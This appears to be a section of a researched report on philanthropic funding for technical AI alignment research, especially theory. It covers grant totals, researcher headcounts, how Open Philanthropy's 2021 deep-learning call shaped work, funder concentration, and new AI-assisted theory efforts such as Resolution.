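Transformer counted about $12 million in Open Philanthropy grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* quotes an analysis that found $28 million for technical AI safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test how AI models perform. That leaves about $9 million for all other technical safety work. The foundation's own total, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $168 million, but it also covers security and fieldbuilding (bringing more people into the subject). The totals differ partly because they cover different things and perhaps partly because the foundation has not published all its grants.

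Only the broadest total has figures after 2024. It rose to $351 million in 2025, and the foundation expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026, the foundation committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated Transformer's narrower count, so it is unclear how much of the increase went to alignment research, or to theory in particular.

### How few people work on theory

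Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work full-time on most lines of technical research.

| Line of research | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations, including ARC's work | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Proofs that a safety method works given enough resources | 5–10 |
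| Agent foundations | no estimate |
| Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into simpler features | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 |
| Correcting models' behaviour through training | more than 500 |

The eight lines of theoretical research with headcount estimates have between 14 and 73 people in total. Even the higher figure is below the lowest estimate for reverse engineering alone. The gap in published work looks smaller, since the review lists 65 recent pieces of theory and 202 on interpretability. But these lists are selective, and a short blog post counts the same as a long paper.

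These figures are rough. Arb Research's staff spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and were not specialists in most of the subjects. They admit that their entries mostly cover problems clear enough to write a paper about, so they probably missed some early-stage theory. They also counted some people more than once. John Wentworth and David Lorell, for example, appear under two theoretical lines, and many interpretability researchers under several. Mathematicians who work on guaranteed-safe AI, the subject of ARIA's programme, are in a separate category of 10 to 100 people.

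The shortage of theorists is too large to be a counting error. But a count for one year can't show what these researchers would have studied if funders had offered money for other work.

### What a call leaves out

In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals on four subjects: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years. The foundation based the call on the possibility that developers would build advanced AI from large neural networks.

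Open Philanthropy had published a draft of its call for proposals for comment. Ryan Carey, who studied AI systems' incentives with methods that don't depend on deep learning, asked whether there would be another call for research that applied equally well to other kinds of AI. He thought a lot of useful and underfunded work was of this sort, though he admitted he was biased. Open Philanthropy replied that it was open to suggestions and would accept more general proposals within its chosen subjects, but would judge them by how well they addressed the problems of deep learning. It had already said it was unlikely to add or remove subjects, and the final call still focused on neural networks.

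A theory like logical induction applies to any reasoner, so it would have done badly by this standard. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* puts the total grants from the call at $14.5 million, though Open Philanthropy has also reported a total of $15.7 million. The foundation had funded theory in the past, and by 2020 it had given MIRI alone a similar sum, though not all of that went to theory.

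The winners included David Bau at Northeastern and Ruth Fong at Princeton, for work on interpretability, and Michael Wellman at Michigan, for work on measuring risks. The money evidently supported research on neural networks, but the list doesn't show whether any of the winners changed research topics to get it.

Later funding calls were broader. Arb Research lists a 2025 call in which Open Philanthropy offered $40 million across 21 research areas, including estimating rare misbehaviour. Naming a subject may achieve little if few people are ready to work on it. The Future of Life Institute and AISI both named logical uncertainty, but neither is known to have funded a project on it.

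### Fitting an idea to a call

One reader of the 2021 draft call had been considering an idea for a while when they realised it might fit under interpretability or truthful AI. They wrote a page and a half that morning to make the connection, so the call affected how they presented the idea.

If researchers change only how they describe their work, funders have less influence than their lists of grants suggest. But a new description can commit researchers to different work. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to set out their steps and experiments and explain how the result would help prevent particular failures of neural networks, and it required winners to report on their progress every six months. Someone who presented an abstract idea as an interpretability project might well end up doing the experiments.

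The Future of Life Institute worried about this in 2015, but there seems to be no good estimate of how often it happens in alignment research, since a successful disguise is hard to detect from outside.

Sometimes a grant supports a researcher who has already moved into an area. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* dates the foundation's grant for Scott Aaronson's research to May 2025, after he had worked on similar questions at OpenAI. The grant probably let him do more of this research and involve other people, but he was already interested in it.

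### Following the jobs

Some researchers have moved to AI companies. Samuel Bowman at New York University and Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto won grants under the 2021 call. Arb Research now lists both at Anthropic, where Bowman leads a team that evaluates models' alignment. Evan Hubinger had gone there from MIRI. Companies pay well, but they also have the newest models and large teams, so it is hard to tell how much pay influenced these moves.

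MIRI's theorists did not leave for lack of money. Abram Demski kept working on the subject with much less secure funding, which suggests that researchers don't simply follow the best salaries.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving drew people towards theory by committing $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theory with experiments and uses AI to speed up both. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it, and its other founders come from AISI's alignment team and the neural network research group Timaeus. Resolution promises pay well above the norms for nonprofits and universities. But one founder, Daniel Murfet, had already given up the security of a tenured post in pure mathematics for the research at Timaeus.

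AISI's alignment team had run the Alignment Project. AISI lost staff to Resolution, which launched in June 2026, and this may partly explain why AISI did not hold the project's second round, planned for that summer. If so, a private donation that increased spending on theory also helped to end a public competition open to theorists everywhere.

Resolution recognises that it could harm other groups because it will compete for the scarce experienced researchers who can lead a new organisation. It does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so young theorists may be unable to work with potential supervisors who move there.

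### When one funder has most of the money

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025, somewhat more than the foundation's own figure. The funders it lists spent roughly $550 million in total, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. These estimates exclude governments and AI companies' own research, and they count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

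When one funder is this large, a small change in its preferences can outweigh a large change in everyone else's. Suppose it provides $75 of every $100 and spends 2% of its money on theory, while the others provide $25 and spend 6%. Theory gets $1.50 from each side, or $3 in all. The large funder could double this total by raising its share for theory from 2% to 6%, while the others would have to raise theirs from 6% to 18%.

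The decision may also depend on very few people. Coefficient Giving has sped up its process so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Applicants get an answer sooner, and one enthusiast has a better chance of getting an unusual project funded, but fewer colleagues can catch a mistake.

Based on the *Bulletin*'s forecasts, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 56% in 2026. Most of this drop depends on rough estimates for two funders: $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation.

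Extra funders do not always bring independent money or judgement. Lightcone Commons, a fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, gets its initial money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, and uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million of other people's money across all its causes in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. This makes the foundation less dependent on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but it also means that more donors rely on its staff's judgement.

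Some of the figures for the field come from Transformer, whose main funder is the foundation, and from a review by Arb Research that the foundation paid for. Both organisations disclose this, and there is no sign that it affected their numbers.

Donors who give the foundation no money may still rely on its judgement, but they don't always follow it. MIRI's two large cryptocurrency donors gave despite the foundation's published doubts about MIRI's theory.

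### The same people in different roles

Dario Amodei reviewed applications to the 2015 competition, advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016, and later co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano won a grant in that competition, advised on MIRI alongside Amodei, and then founded ARC, which Open Philanthropy funded. Nick Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI. In 2021, he and Asya Bergal wrote the account of AI risk on which the foundation based its call for deep learning proposals. Bergal was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund that year. Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the discussion of MIRI as Open Philanthropy's executive director, now works at Anthropic.

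In a field this small, almost anyone who can judge a proposal well will also be doing research, running an organisation or advising a funder. Excluding them would leave reviewers who need a long time to understand the problem and may misread a paper, as one of MIRI's reviewers seems to have done in 2016. Specialists also don't always favour their own approach. Christiano was more optimistic about MIRI's theory than the other advisers, although he was developing a different one.

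There is no public evidence that any of these people used an advisory role to win a grant. A more serious concern is that they may share assumptions and so make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five judges has a 20% chance of seeing the value of a strange but good idea. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of them sees it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If the judges all think alike, it is only 20%. A fund that relies on a single enthusiast therefore needs judges who know the subject and think differently from one another.

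Open Philanthropy collected examples of promising research topics from its technical advisers, who worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and from other AI researchers interested in alignment. It chose what to look for by assuming that people would build powerful AI with the methods most common at the time. This assumption was sensible and has so far turned out to be right, but a list made this way will include little about logical uncertainty, however fair the advisers are.

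The foundation sometimes looked beyond this circle, as when it searched for a respected researcher who was enthusiastic about MIRI, but the people running the search still had to decide whose enthusiasm counted.

### Would the field have moved anyway?

The largest line of work in Arb Research's survey suggests that much alignment research would have happened without philanthropic funding. More than 500 people work on correcting models' behaviour through training, mostly in AI companies. These companies need models that follow instructions, so they would have hired many of these people anyway.

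Neural networks also became much easier to study. By 2021, anyone could download the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J, and customers could pay OpenAI to fine-tune its larger models. MIRI had no comparable systems to experiment on when it wrote its agenda in 2014. Open Philanthropy pointed grant applicants to the new models and offered to cover OpenAI's charges, but many researchers would probably have turned to these models even without a grant.

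MIRI's own history supports this explanation, since its leaders closed their theory team because of AI's rapid progress and no funder forced them to.

Shorter forecasts have influenced funders too. The head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety now expects transformative AI sooner, mainly because of rapid AI progress, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' growing revenue, and personal experience with the models. One team at the foundation plans for the possibility that such AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams also prepare for longer timelines. Deep learning and funding therefore overlap as explanations, because deep learning affected researchers partly through funders.

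Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive don't alone determine what a funder supports. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's theory would be least useful if transformative AI came soon. Ten years later, when forecasts were shorter, the same foundation made its largest grant for technical safety to Resolution, an organisation that emphasises theory. Resolution's theory is closer to modern AI than MIRI's was, and AI systems can now help to develop it, but it took judgement to decide that these differences mattered more than the shortage of time.

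Deep learning probably explains most of the shift towards neural networks, though funders probably sped it up. Funders have more influence over small fields. Vanessa Kosoy's agenda has three full-time researchers and, according to Arb Research, four funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, AISI and Coefficient Giving. If one of them withdrew, the agenda might lose a third of its researchers. A grant of the same size would make little difference to the 100 to 200 people who reverse-engineer neural networks.

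Better evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, to see what each group was studying years later. Open Philanthropy looked at the 2015 projects near the cut-off, but only those that had received money.

### AI that can prove theorems

Theoretical research used to be cheap because a theorist mainly needed a salary. Resolution also wants to spend heavily on computing. It argues that some alignment research can now be automated because coding agents, which have improved rapidly since late 2025, can run experiments, and leading AI models have begun to make discoveries in mathematics. Its examples include AI's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry.

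Resolution thinks theory helps with automation because it gives researchers another way to reject bad ideas. An AI system can produce far more proposals than people have time to assess. Researchers can discard some because the proofs fail, and others because experiments contradict the theory. Resolution expects proofs to rule out bad directions much more efficiently than experiments. But its proofs will deal with simplified models, so it will still need experiments to test whether the results apply to real systems.

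Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than 13 times Transformer's figure for all of Open Philanthropy's alignment and oversight grants in 2024. It is also nearly a hundred times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for its seven theory projects in 2025, though Resolution will also do experiments and will spend the money over more than one year. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation.

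Coefficient Giving is also paying for mathematicians to enter the field. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute. Hemmadi (2026) reported in The Logic that Tsimerman would be scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to quantify the risks of AI. In May 2026, an OpenAI model made an important discovery on a geometry problem that Tsimerman had tried to solve. In July, he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

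These two grants are good evidence that AI's progress in mathematics has changed what a major funder will support. They don't yet show that theoretical research has become cheaper. Each proof may take less of a person's time, but Resolution plans to grow to 40–80 staff within two years and buy a lot of computing power. If the early work succeeds, it hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100 million to $150 million.

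It is also unclear how much AI can help with the hardest part, which Resolution suggests may be choosing good definitions. At its launch, Resolution thought AI models had much less of the necessary judgement than the best human researchers. That judgement mattered for logical induction, where finding the right criterion was a large part of the achievement. Even if AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main objection of 2016 still applies, that the theorems might be irrelevant to real AI.

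Resolution hopes to reduce this risk by having theorists and experimenters work closely together. It expects some ideas from agent foundations and heuristic arguments could improve the training of today's language models, though their inventors had more distant goals. But it admits that automation may not work in time, because AI models make mistakes that can be very hard to catch in work that depends on judgement.

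Its list of research interests includes both subjects, along with estimating the probability of rare events. But it plans to start with only some of the listed areas, depending on which research directors join. It doesn't mention logical uncertainty by name in either of its announcements.
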